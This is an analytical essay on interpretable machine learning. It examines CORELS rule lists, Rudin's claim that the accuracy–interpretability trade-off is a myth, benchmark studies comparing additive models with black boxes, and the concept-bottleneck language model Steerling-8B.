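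CORELS can't try every possible list because there are far too many, so it builds lists rule by rule and discards whole families at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of the cases, which gives R = 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. The algorithm then considers the lists that start with a particular pair of rules that already misclassifies 36% of the cases. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Every list that starts with this pair must therefore have an R of at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, which is worse than 0.37, so the algorithm can skip them all.

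To speed up the search further, CORELS skips rules that cover too few people to reduce the error by more than the penalty for adding a rule. If two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, it continues only with the more accurate one. Once it has examined or ruled out every list, the best one it has found is certain to have the lowest R. Rudin says the search took under a minute on the Florida data.

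The guarantee holds only for the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions the researchers gave the algorithm. A better list might exist with other age bands, and the best list for past cases may not be the best for new ones. The exact ages also deserve little weight, because the list appears in Rudin's slides with bands of 19–20 and 21–22, and Lawless and colleagues warn that small changes in the training data can alter rule-based models. CORELS can establish whether a disappointing result comes from the limits of short rule lists or from a poor search.

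### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Taken literally, she is denying only that the trade-off is inevitable, and Duke's tie on the FICO data is enough to support that. She also claims more broadly that complicated and simple models often show no significant difference in performance when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. She adds that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box.

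One reason is that people have already put the data into a useful form. A column such as "percentage of accounts never paid late" means something by itself, while a single pixel does not. Much of a neural network's advantage on images comes from building useful features out of pixels. Chen and colleagues therefore expected most methods to do about equally well on the FICO data, so they chose to build a readable model.

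The Duke team's tests support the premise and show how much the preparation mattered. With the original 23 factors, a two-layer neural network was right 68.4% of the time and logistic regression 69.9%. With the yes/no questions the team made from those factors, both were right 73.1% of the time. Part of the gain probably comes from missing values, which FICO's file codes as −7, −8 and −9 and which a model could otherwise treat as very low numbers. Duke's second layer made little difference, since a version without subscales was right 73.6% of the time. Making the factors readable therefore also helped the black boxes, which would otherwise have been less accurate than Duke's model by a wider margin.

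Rules that use meaningful columns can still leave part of a decision unexplained. Both of IBM's rules depend on the external risk estimate, which summarizes other risk markers. An applicant who learns that the estimate was too low knows which condition failed, but not what lowered the estimate.

Rudin's next premise is that many different models predict about equally well, so a readable one is probably among them (the Rashomon set argument). Both tasks fit this premise. On the prepared FICO data, logistic regression, a two-layer network and a strong version of boosted trees were within 0.1 points of one another. But whether models perform "about equally well" depends on the stakes as well as the statistics. The 1.4-point gap between IBM's rules and the random forest amounts to 14 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants, which a large lender might not consider negligible.

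The most serious objection is that both tasks are noisy. Suppose even a perfect model using the 23 factors would be right only 75% of the time. Any competent method would get close to 75%, and a tie between a rule list and a neural network would mostly show that the data left little room for improvement. The FICO results are consistent with this, since networks with four and eight layers did no better than a network with two, though that doesn't prove that the limit has been reached. The contest data may also be harder to predict than ordinary lending, where far fewer than half of borrowers default.

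I think this objection restricts Rudin's conclusion without overturning it.

Where no model can predict default or rearrest very accurately, a lender or a court gains nothing from a black box, so the readable model is still the better choice. But that limit on accuracy depends on the available data as well as on how predictable people are. A bank that could see every transaction in an account might predict default much better than anyone can from 23 summary factors, and a neural network might then find patterns that a scorecard misses. Equal performance on noisy tabular data is also poor evidence about how the two kinds of model compare on tasks with little noise, such as recognising handwritten digits.

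The remaining premise is that people use what they learn from reading a model to improve the data and the next version. Rudin's main evidence is the New York power grid project, but COMPAS illustrates the kind of error she has in mind. Staff enter its factors by hand, and Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1% of the entries, a survey with 137 factors has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. The 1% is an assumption, but such mistakes do happen. She cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole after someone miscalculated his score. A list that needs only age, sex and prior offences leaves much less room for typing errors, and the person it concerns can check it. Readers can also see what such a list leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.

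Lawless and colleagues trained a rule set on the Florida data with a constraint that kept error rates similar for Black people and everyone else. It was right 65.1% of the time, and the gaps between the two groups were small. But one of its two rules applies only to people who are not Black, and the other only to Black men, so it can never predict rearrest for a Black woman, whatever her record. Anyone who reads the rules can notice this fault, which isn't visible from average accuracy. The researchers suggest adding constraints for each combination of race and sex.

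Neither the FICO contest nor the comparison with COMPAS tests whether such discoveries make interpretable models more accurate in the end, because both used fixed data. The prepared FICO factors also improved the black boxes, so a team could use an interpretable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the cleaned data. Rudin also accepts using black boxes as a benchmark while a team develops an interpretable model. A direct test would give several teams the same raw records, have some use interpretable models and others use black boxes, and compare their final predictions on new cases.

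## Comparisons of models across many data sets

The FICO and rearrest results cover only two data sets, but several research groups have compared models across many more, still with tabular data. The strongest black-box model is usually a set of boosted trees, which consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for building them. The strongest interpretable models are often generalized additive models.

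### How an additive model adds up a prediction

Linear regression gives each feature a single weight, so every extra degree of temperature changes the prediction by the same amount. A generalized additive model replaces the weight with a curve. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write it as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k),

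where x₁ to x_k are the features and each g is a curve learned from the data. In an invented example, a city predicts how many bicycles will pass a counter on a rainy Sunday:

| Term | Value that day | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 2,400 |
| Temperature curve | 18 °C | +600 |
| Rain curve | 4 mm | −350 |
| Day-of-week curve | Sunday | −500 |
| Rain and day together | 4 mm on a Sunday | −200 |
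| Prediction | | 1,950 |

Without the last term, the model would predict 2,150. That term is pairwise, meaning it depends on two features at once. The city might need it because rain keeps more leisure cyclists at home on a Sunday than commuters on a Tuesday. Separate curves for rain and day can't represent that difference. If the outcome is yes or no, the model puts the sum through the logistic function to get a probability, as Duke's credit model did. Fair Isaac's scorecards were also additive, but they used points for ranges of values instead of smooth curves.

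Most of these comparisons count an additive model as interpretable because a person can draw each curve and read off its contribution. This is a weaker standard than being able to keep the whole model in mind. Pairwise terms multiply quickly (the 23 factors in the FICO data form 253 possible pairs), so designers often keep only a few.

Researchers at Microsoft developed the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves from small trees. It cycles through the features many times, adding a tree for one feature at a time, so all the temperature trees add up to one temperature curve. Older methods join smooth pieces into a curve and penalise it for bending too much. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) warn that different fitting methods don't always learn the same things and that their explanations can contradict each other. The curves,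 like the weights in the Fat Scorecard, therefore don't necessarily show how the world works.

### Additive models against black boxes

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a 2020 review, cites a finding by Hand from more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference could still matter a great deal to a hospital or a lender.

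*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven other models on 20 data sets, ten for regression (predicting a number) and ten for classification (predicting a category). The other models were five black boxes (random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two kinds of neural network), a decision tree, and linear or logistic regression. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers searched extensively for good settings and ran 68,500 models in all. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. This counts against the necessity claim, but black boxes could still perform slightly better on most data sets.

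*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.9094 for LightGBM and about 0.908 for both EBM and XGBoost on 24 real data sets. At those scores, LightGBM would correctly order about 14 more pairs than EBM out of 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. Across a larger set of 40 data sets, including 16 synthetic ones, EBM had the best average rank of the six models tested.

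The same experiments included two versions of a more compact model, which limits how much a person has to read. These had 14 to 28 times fewer parts than the three leading models, and their mean AUC was 0.6 to 1.4 points lower (a point is 0.01). Interpretability therefore lowered performance in these tests by about 0.14 points if a model only needs parts that people can draw, and by several times as much if it also has to be short.

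Averages close to a tie can hide an accuracy gap for plain additive models, which have no pairwise terms. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared additive models with and without pairwise terms to XGBoost on 24 real data sets. It also introduced CALM, a model in which a feature's curve can change with the values of other features. CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap between plain additive models and XGBoost in regression, and 31% in classification. In classification, CALM tied with the plain EBM on seven of the ten data sets and matched or beat XGBoost on six. Pairwise terms helped more in regression, where an EBM with them was more accurate than CALM on eight of the 14 data sets.

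The largest collection is TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular data sets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used it to test the researchers' own additive model with pairwise terms. The researchers, from the universities of Essex and Edinburgh, did not tune the model's settings. It came 11th of 29 models in regression and seventh of 32 in classification. Several black boxes did better, but most of the other models did worse. Its readability is more doubtful than its performance, because it includes a term for every pair of features, which means 190 surfaces for a data set with 20 features. Some of its curves also bend sharply where there are no data.

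Dimitriadis and colleagues then tested how well models predict new cases that differ from the old ones, a problem David Cox had raised against Breiman. They removed a connected region from the middle of each data set, trained the models on the rest, and tested them on the missing region. An algorithm chose regions that a simpler model predicted badly. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. Both the additive model and LightGBM did worse on the missing regions, but the additive model's R² fell less on 18 of 22 data sets.

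The average difference in the loss was 0.25, but two data sets accounted for more than half of the total, and the median was only about 0.12. Smooth curves probably had the advantage because they continue across a gap, while trees predict in flat steps. The regions still lay inside the range of the data, so this result only partly answers Cox's objection.

Doohan and her colleagues, at universities in Limerick and Vienna, reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on a total of 430 data sets. The papers reported that the network was better on 27% of the data sets, the additive model was better on 19%, and the two were equivalent on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest. When the researchers analysed the reported errors directly, they found that neither type of model was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on larger data sets with more features,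 though this advantage narrowed over the years.

The review contains little evidence about large networks. Where papers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had only one. The median data set had about 1,400 rows and seven features. With so few rows, estimation error can cancel out much of a flexible model's advantage.

### Regression and classification

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison between interpretable and other models depends on which interpretable model is used. It can't show how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because the researchers tested only interpretable models. The group, at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, tested nine methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 classification data sets. For each split of the data, they tried up to 50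 combinations of settings per method. They limited the settings to keep the models readable, for example by allowing decision trees at most six levels.

In regression, the methods ranked in a clear order by R². EBM came first, followed by a group made up of symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), another additive model, and a regression with squared and multiplied features. Decision trees and ordinary linear regression were in the bottom group. A study that used linear regression to represent all interpretable models would therefore often overstate how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

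Billa and colleagues measured classification performance with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. EBM scored slightly higher than the other methods, and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly. The remaining methods' scores overlapped so much that the researchers found no stable order. They also tried to predict a data set's difficulty from properties such as its size and how similar neighbouring cases were. Their predictions had an R² of 0.64 for regression but only 0.28 for classification.

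Part of the reason may be how the two tasks are scored. In regression, a straight line loses accuracy wherever the true relationship bends. In classification, a model that gives a borrower a 60% chance of default makes the same prediction as one that gives 90%, so quite different models can get the same score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers still found no stable order when they repeated the analysis with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. They suggest that when classes overlap, the result depends on both where a model draws the boundary and how accurate its probabilities are, in ways that vary from one data set to the next. They did not test this conjecture separately.

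The results also bear on Rudin's complaint about CART. GOSDT, one of the classification methods, searches for the best small tree much as CORELS searches for the best rule list. Its trees were much smaller than those from the ordinary rule-of-thumb method, but they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to find. However, the settings imposed a penalty of at least 0.01 for each extra leaf (the equivalent of λ in CORELS), and a lower penalty might have produced larger and more accurate trees.

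Symbolic regression showed a similar trade-off, performing very well on small data sets but less well relative to other methods on large ones. Tripling its training time on ten of the large data sets made almost no difference. Its formulas stayed short even when there were enough data to support longer ones, and the researchers think this preference for short formulas limited its performance. If they are right, a strict limit on length reduces performance more as data sets grow.

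### Bicycle traffic and a ranking of models

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) asked in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning* whether accuracy falls steadily as models become more interpretable. The researchers, at universities in Munich and Passau, predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. They trained the models on a random half of the days in each year and tested them on the other half. For most types of model, they fitted one version with few parameters, one with many, and one with tuned settings.

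They first ranked the types of model by interpretability, following a 2019 survey by Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues. Within each type, they ranked models with fewer parameters as more interpretable. Among the interpretable models, the less interpretable ones tended to have a higher R², with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among the black boxes, the correlation was −0.05, or practically none. With only the tuned models, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.20, so the contrast depends partly on including untuned black boxes.

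The ranking could produce this pattern even if interpretability itself didn't reduce accuracy. Suppose a decision tree with three leaves has an R² of 0.50, one with 15 leaves 0.68, and one with 60 leaves 0.72, while forests of 10, 100 and 1,000 trees all score about 0.74. Accuracy then rises with the number of parameters among the trees and stays flat among the forests. The smallest tree does badly because three leaves are too few to capture the effects of the weather, while even the smallest forest is flexible enough. Since the researchers deliberately included small versions, some of their interpretable models were probably too simple for the task.

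The performance lost by requiring interpretability is the gap between the best interpretable model and the best model overall, which a correlation across all the models also doesn't measure. Obster and colleagues report that interpretable boosting models, especially those with interactions between features, often did better than the black-box models. For bicycle counts, then, the loss could be close to zero even though the simplest models did worst.

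Another problem is that Obster and colleagues say the scale's correlation with performance validates the scale. If people accept a measure of interpretability because it correlates with lower performance, they can't also use that correlation as independent evidence that interpretability lowers performance. Whether any such ranking is valid is a separate question, and the researchers acknowledge that their order of model types is subjective.

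### Ratings from written reviews

Text does not come in columns with ready-made meanings, so Rudin's argument gives less reason to expect interpretable models to perform as well as black-box ones. Atrey and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model on the task of inferring ratings from written reviews. Performance generally improved as interpretability decreased, but not at every step, and in some cases an interpretable model was the better choice.

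Text is difficult for simple models partly because words change each other's meaning. A model that gives each word in a product review a fixed weight would count "good" in the product's favour even in "not good". Adding a term for "not good" fixes that case, but reviewers can express the same thing in many other ways, and a model with a term for each would be too long to read.

### Tabular foundation models

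The near-ties between additive models and boosted trees would matter less if a new kind of black box were much better than both. The main candidates are tabular foundation models, such as the TabPFN family. Developers train a large neural network once on many tables, often artificial ones. A user then gives the network a new table with known outcomes and the rows to predict, and the network predicts their outcomes without further training. Nobody can draw the network's computation as a set of curves, so it is a black box.

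In April 2026, Ermut, of the technology research firm AIMultiple, tested SAP-RPT-1-OSS, a foundation model from the software company SAP, against LightGBM and CatBoost on 17 data sets. SAP's model did best on two of the three smallest data sets, which had 178 to 435 rows. This hints that pretraining helps when data are scarce, but three data sets are too few to rely on. The test also included no additive model, so it can't show whether the gap between black boxes and interpretable models has widened.

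Cost is unlikely to keep people from using these models. In a benchmark by AIMultiple, TabPFN-3.5 averaged 4.3 seconds per round of training and testing. The whole benchmark cost $0.68 in rented computing for TabPFN-3.5 and about $27 for another model, TabFM. These figures don't measure accuracy. To find out whether foundation models have increased the accuracy people give up by choosing an interpretable model, researchers would have to compare them with well-tuned additive models that include pairwise terms, using the same data sets, and report the size of each gap.

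Foundation models could also make interpretable models better or easier to build. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which pairwise terms an additive model should include. *GAMformer*, trained only on synthetic data, produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The network that produces the curves is hard to understand, but a user can read the finished additive model and check its predictions by addition.

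## Steerling-8B, a language model built on named concepts

Pixels and fragments of text don't have clear meanings the way a table's columns do, so designers who want an interpretable model for images or text first have to create meaningful features. In 2020, Koh and colleagues at Stanford and Google proposed doing this with a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a model base its predictions on concepts people have named.

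Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, illustrate the design with Koh's example of grading joint disease from knee X-rays. One network looks at the X-ray and scores concepts that doctors use, such as the space in the joint and bony growths on the thigh bone. A second network sees only those scores and predicts the grade. Training reduces two losses at once:

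total loss = error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is zero, the scores can represent anything that helps predict the grade. A larger λ brings them closer to the doctors' labels. A doctor can correct a wrong score for the joint space, and the second network then produces a new grade. The method is expensive because people have to label every training image with its concepts as well as its grade.

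The list of concepts may also leave out something the grade depends on. In that case the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in its scores for the listed concepts, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the grade depends partly on the patient's sex, which isn't on the list. The first network could score a narrowed joint as 0.91 for men and 0.94 for women, and the second network could learn to use the difference. A doctor would read both scores as "narrowed joint" and miss that they also encode sex. Sinha and Zhang report that Mahinpei and colleagues, who identified the problem in 2021, found significant leakage when the two networks were trained together, even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated.

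Some later designs give the second network extra information, such as unlabelled concepts or direct access to the image. This side channel can restore accuracy and reduce the need for leakage, but people can't inspect what passes through it. Even a labelled concept may not represent what its name suggests. When researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, some bottleneck models still gave the hidden concept a value.

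### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B applies the idea to a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The start-up Guide Labs released it on 23 February 2026 with the post *Steerling-8B* (2026). In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) described it as the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. Most of the evidence about it comes from Guide Labs' June technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The company launched a platform called Clarity the same month, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

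Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling is a diffusion model, which means it learns by filling in hidden tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several at once, while most language models write one token at a time.

The training text had more than a trillion tokens, too many for people to label by hand, so Guide Labs had another language model, Mistral Small, tag 44 million short passages with their topics, purpose and tone. A clustering program sorted 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. After removing incoherent groups and merging near-duplicates, the company had a library of 33,732 concepts, almost all named by Mistral. About 38% of the concepts belong to science, 15% to technology and 8% to medicine. A smaller model then used the library to label the training text.

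These labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. Steerling therefore combines its scores for the individual tokens during training. If it gives "investing" a score of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on three tokens, the chance that at least one of them expresses the concept is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.64. If the passage is labelled as being about investing, training pushes this number towards 1.

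### Adding up one token's score

Steerling's 32 layers turn the text into a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. An ordinary language model uses the hidden state to give every possible token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are the 33,732 in the library. Each has a direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the concept counts at that position. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way, but the model forms them during training and they have no names. The residual is what remains after subtracting both parts from the hidden state. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for any one token.

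The last step, from the hidden state to the scores, is linear, so each token's score is a sum of contributions. In this invented example, the model is scoring the word "shares" as the ending of "She put her savings into":

| Part | Activation | Push towards "shares" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: investing | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Known: risk | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Known: home cooking | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
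| Unknown concept 41,207 | 0.8 | 5.0 | +4.0 |
| Other unknown concepts | | | +1.0 |
| Residual | | | +1.0 |
| Score | | | 8.0 |

If a user sets "investing" to zero at this step and changes nothing else, the score for "shares" drops to exactly 6.2. A rival word with a score of 7.0 would then overtake it.

This is the same kind of addition as in the bicycle forecast. Anyone can check the temperature and the rain, but Steerling's activations come out of 32 layers that people can't follow. The last step is inherently interpretable, while the network that produces its inputs is still a black box. Guide Labs accepts this and says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

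The exact sum also doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. The residual is whatever remains of the hidden state after the other two parts are subtracted, so the three parts would add up even if the concepts were nonsense. The company's earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described cutting the direct path from the hidden state to the output so that every prediction must go through concepts. The released model keeps a residual, so some of each prediction can bypass them.

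How much the concepts contribute to the model's output therefore depends on training. Guide Labs trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, and penalises overlap between the two. It also drops the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the model learns to rely on it less. To limit leakage, it begins by replacing the model's own activations for known concepts with the correct labels, as Koh and colleagues had done. The replacement rate falls from 100% to 50% in the main training run and to zero in a shorter second phase, because correct labels will not be available when the model is in use.

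### The cost in prediction loss

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it. Some were ordinary models that generate one token at a time, and others were diffusion models. Their backbones (the network without the concept layer) had 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each amount of computation, the researchers estimated the lowest prediction loss that each type of model could reach. The loss is lower when a model gives the correct tokens a higher probability.

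The models with concepts did slightly worse. Guide Labs describes the gap as a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale, but gives no single figure for it. In the fitted curves, however, the gap shrinks as computation increases. Ten times more computation lowers the loss of ordinary models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the figures are about 11% and 15%.

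There is little reason to expect the models with concepts to eventually overtake the others, as they would if these trends continued. The company attributes the trends to the heavy burden that the concept library places on very small models. The library accounts for about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the library's shrinking share of parameters. The results are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly within the range tested, but they can't establish that it stays constant beyond that range.

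The range of computation is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the company's summary. The runs without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so the two sets overlap across only a factor of ten. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs. Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts for comparison.

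The company used the small runs to forecast Steerling's loss. The forecast was 2.61 and the result was 2.72, so Steerling gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than expected. That's a fairly good forecast for a model so much larger than the small runs, and a simpler method missed by four times as much. But it only tests whether the performance of a model with concepts is predictable, and an ordinary model of the same size might have done much better or only slightly better.

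In another experiment, Guide Labs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the residual, so that everything had to pass through known or unknown concepts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, this model was right about 31% of the time, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model without the residual lost nearly half of its lead over guessing. Its prediction loss was also clearly worse throughout training. Because of these results, Guide Labs kept the residual. The small penalty in the scaling runs therefore applies to a bottleneck that information can bypass through the residual, and a complete bottleneck would reduce performance more.

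### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs compares Steerling with six open models of similar size. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the second column shows roughly how much computation each model's training took relative to Steerling's:

| Model | Compute | Average | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA | GSM8K | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
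| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 79.1 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 67.5 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 24.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 48.7 | 16.0 |

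MMLU and ARC-C consist of exam questions, the next three tests cover everyday reasoning, and the last two cover mathematics. Steerling scores about 6 points, or 11%, below the other six models' average of 57.8. The company uses this average to claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation, but Steerling is almost 16 points behind OLMo 2.

Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without that test, Steerling averages 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. Steerling's GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after the second phase of training, in which the company added much more mathematics and code. The higher score therefore mostly reflects the choice of training text.

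LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B in design because it is also a diffusion model, and it took only about twice as much computation. It scores 10 points higher on average, but the two models learned from different data, so the gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone. Benchmark scores show that a model with named concepts can be useful, while the paired scaling runs are better evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance.

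### Interpretability and capability improving together

Guide Labs measures interpretability in four ways. All four improved with more computation in the small models, both ordinary and diffusion, and the company again used the trends to forecast Steerling's results:

| Measure | What it tests | Forecast | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the model detects the labelled concepts in a passage | 0.002 | 0.002 |
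| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether known and unknown concepts carry overlapping information | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (at most 1) | The share of a score that comes from known and unknown concepts | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether the tokens a concept favours most match its name | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs concludes that models become easier to understand as they become more capable. The small runs support this on the company's own measures, although the fitted trends explain only 50% to 73% of the variation, depending on the measure. In Steerling's own training, however, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then fell, and the overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply in the last third. Guide Labs attributes the overlap to the training schedule, and the second phase of training reduced it.

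More computation can raise both performance and interpretability, but when the amount of computation is fixed, a designer may still have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Removing the residual, for example, raised the concept contribution to 1 but lowered performance.

### The share that has no name

A concept contribution of 0.876 means that the residual accounts for about 12% of the size of the contributions to a score, but the other 88% combines known and unknown concepts. In the invented example, the known concepts contribute 2, the unknown ones 5 and the residual 1, so the concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, even though the named concepts account for only a quarter of the score. The measure would be the same if the known concepts contributed 5 and the unknown ones 2. Guide Labs doesn't report the two shares separately, so users can't work out from its headline figure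 how much of a typical prediction passes through named concepts.

The unknown concepts resemble the side channels in earlier bottleneck models, because the company trains them to carry whatever the named concepts leave out. They are easier to study than a residual, since each has a fixed direction that a researcher can examine and try to name. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the company presents 50 of them. This suggests people can understand some unknown concepts, but 50 out of roughly 100,000 is too few to judge the rest.

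The residual seems to matter less after training than during it. Guide Labs reports that removing it at test time had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the experiment in which training without a residual hurt performance, because Steerling had a residual to help it learn, and randomly dropping that residual had already trained the model to work without it.

### Whether the labels fit

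To measure alignment, Guide Labs has Mistral rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens the concept pushes up most. A rating of 3 means many of the tokens are off topic, and 4 means most of them fit. Steerling's average of 3.77 suggests that its labels are mostly right but imprecise. Mistral also wrote the labels, so its ratings are not fully independent.

The company had people check the labels too. In the first round, nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, without seeing the concept's name. They judged that 55% of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept and that 17% were incoherent or noisy. In the second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72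 or less.

This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of related words. But the annotators judged words from the training text, so it doesn't test whether Steerling's internal activation for "investing" represents investing and nothing else. Guide Labs recognises the danger of leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would still give that concept's exact contribution, but its label would be incomplete. None of the four measures would reliably detect this. The independence loss compares known concepts with unknown ones, not a concept with its own label.

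Guide Labs also reports that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. If this figure applies to the concepts within one passage, an absent concept outranks a present one 3.8% of the time. Since a passage contains only a few of the 33,732 concepts, about 1,280 absent concepts would rank above a present one on average. Some of the concepts counted as absent may be present, because the labels are incomplete. The labels are also approximate. When Mistral rated the concepts that the smaller labelling model had assigned to new passages, the average rating was 2.94 out of 5.

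Steering gives more direct evidence of what the concepts mean. A user adds a concept's direction to the model's hidden states, and the text should move towards that concept. The company tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts and used Mistral to rate how strongly the text expressed each one, from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.03 without steering. With steering, it was 1.07 after the main training run and 1.25 after the second phase. Many of the directions therefore have meanings close to their labels.

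Before the second phase, though, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model. Guide Labs links this failure to less frequent concepts. Steering also made the writing worse. Describing the concept in the prompt expressed it a little less strongly (0.91) but produced much better text, rated 1.59 out of 2 for quality compared with 0.97 for steering. The second phase raised the rating for steered text only to 1.06.

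Even an accurate label may not explain an error, because most of the library's concepts are topics. If Steerling answers 17 when the correct sum is 18, the concept "arithmetic" could be equally active for both numbers. A user would then learn that the passage was about arithmetic, but not where the calculation went wrong.

An outside test points to the same limitation. *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026) replaced Steerling's concept activations with chosen values to see whether this would correct the model's mistakes. The paper concludes that such methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the models represent the relevant information almost perfectly. This is evidence against using concepts to correct errors, but not against the claim that they contribute to the output. The paper also describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, when only about 8% are, so it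 may overestimate how much medical detail the library contains.

### Training on the measures

Soon after the release, a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The general worry is that a measure becomes less informative once a model is trained to do well on it.

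Steerling's design answers part of this objection. Each score is a sum that includes the concepts' contributions, so a concept with a large contribution does affect the output. But the model's earlier layers could still determine the token first and then activate concepts that fit it. In that case the sum would be correct, but a reader would be wrong to take the concepts as the reason the model produced that token.

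Training also affects some measures more than others. Guide Labs trains the model directly on the concept loss and the independence loss, and it trains the unknown concepts in a way that raises the concept contribution. A high concept contribution can mean little, because in the experiment without a residual it was 1 by construction. Guide Labs acknowledges that this was not a sign of a better decomposition.

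Known concept alignment is more informative, because nothing in the main training run rewarded it directly. Its rating had reached 3.73 by the end of that run. In the second phase, the company trained the model to produce a concept's characteristic words whenever someone injects that concept's direction, which comes close to training on alignment. The rating rose only to 3.77, so the second phase probably didn't inflate it much.

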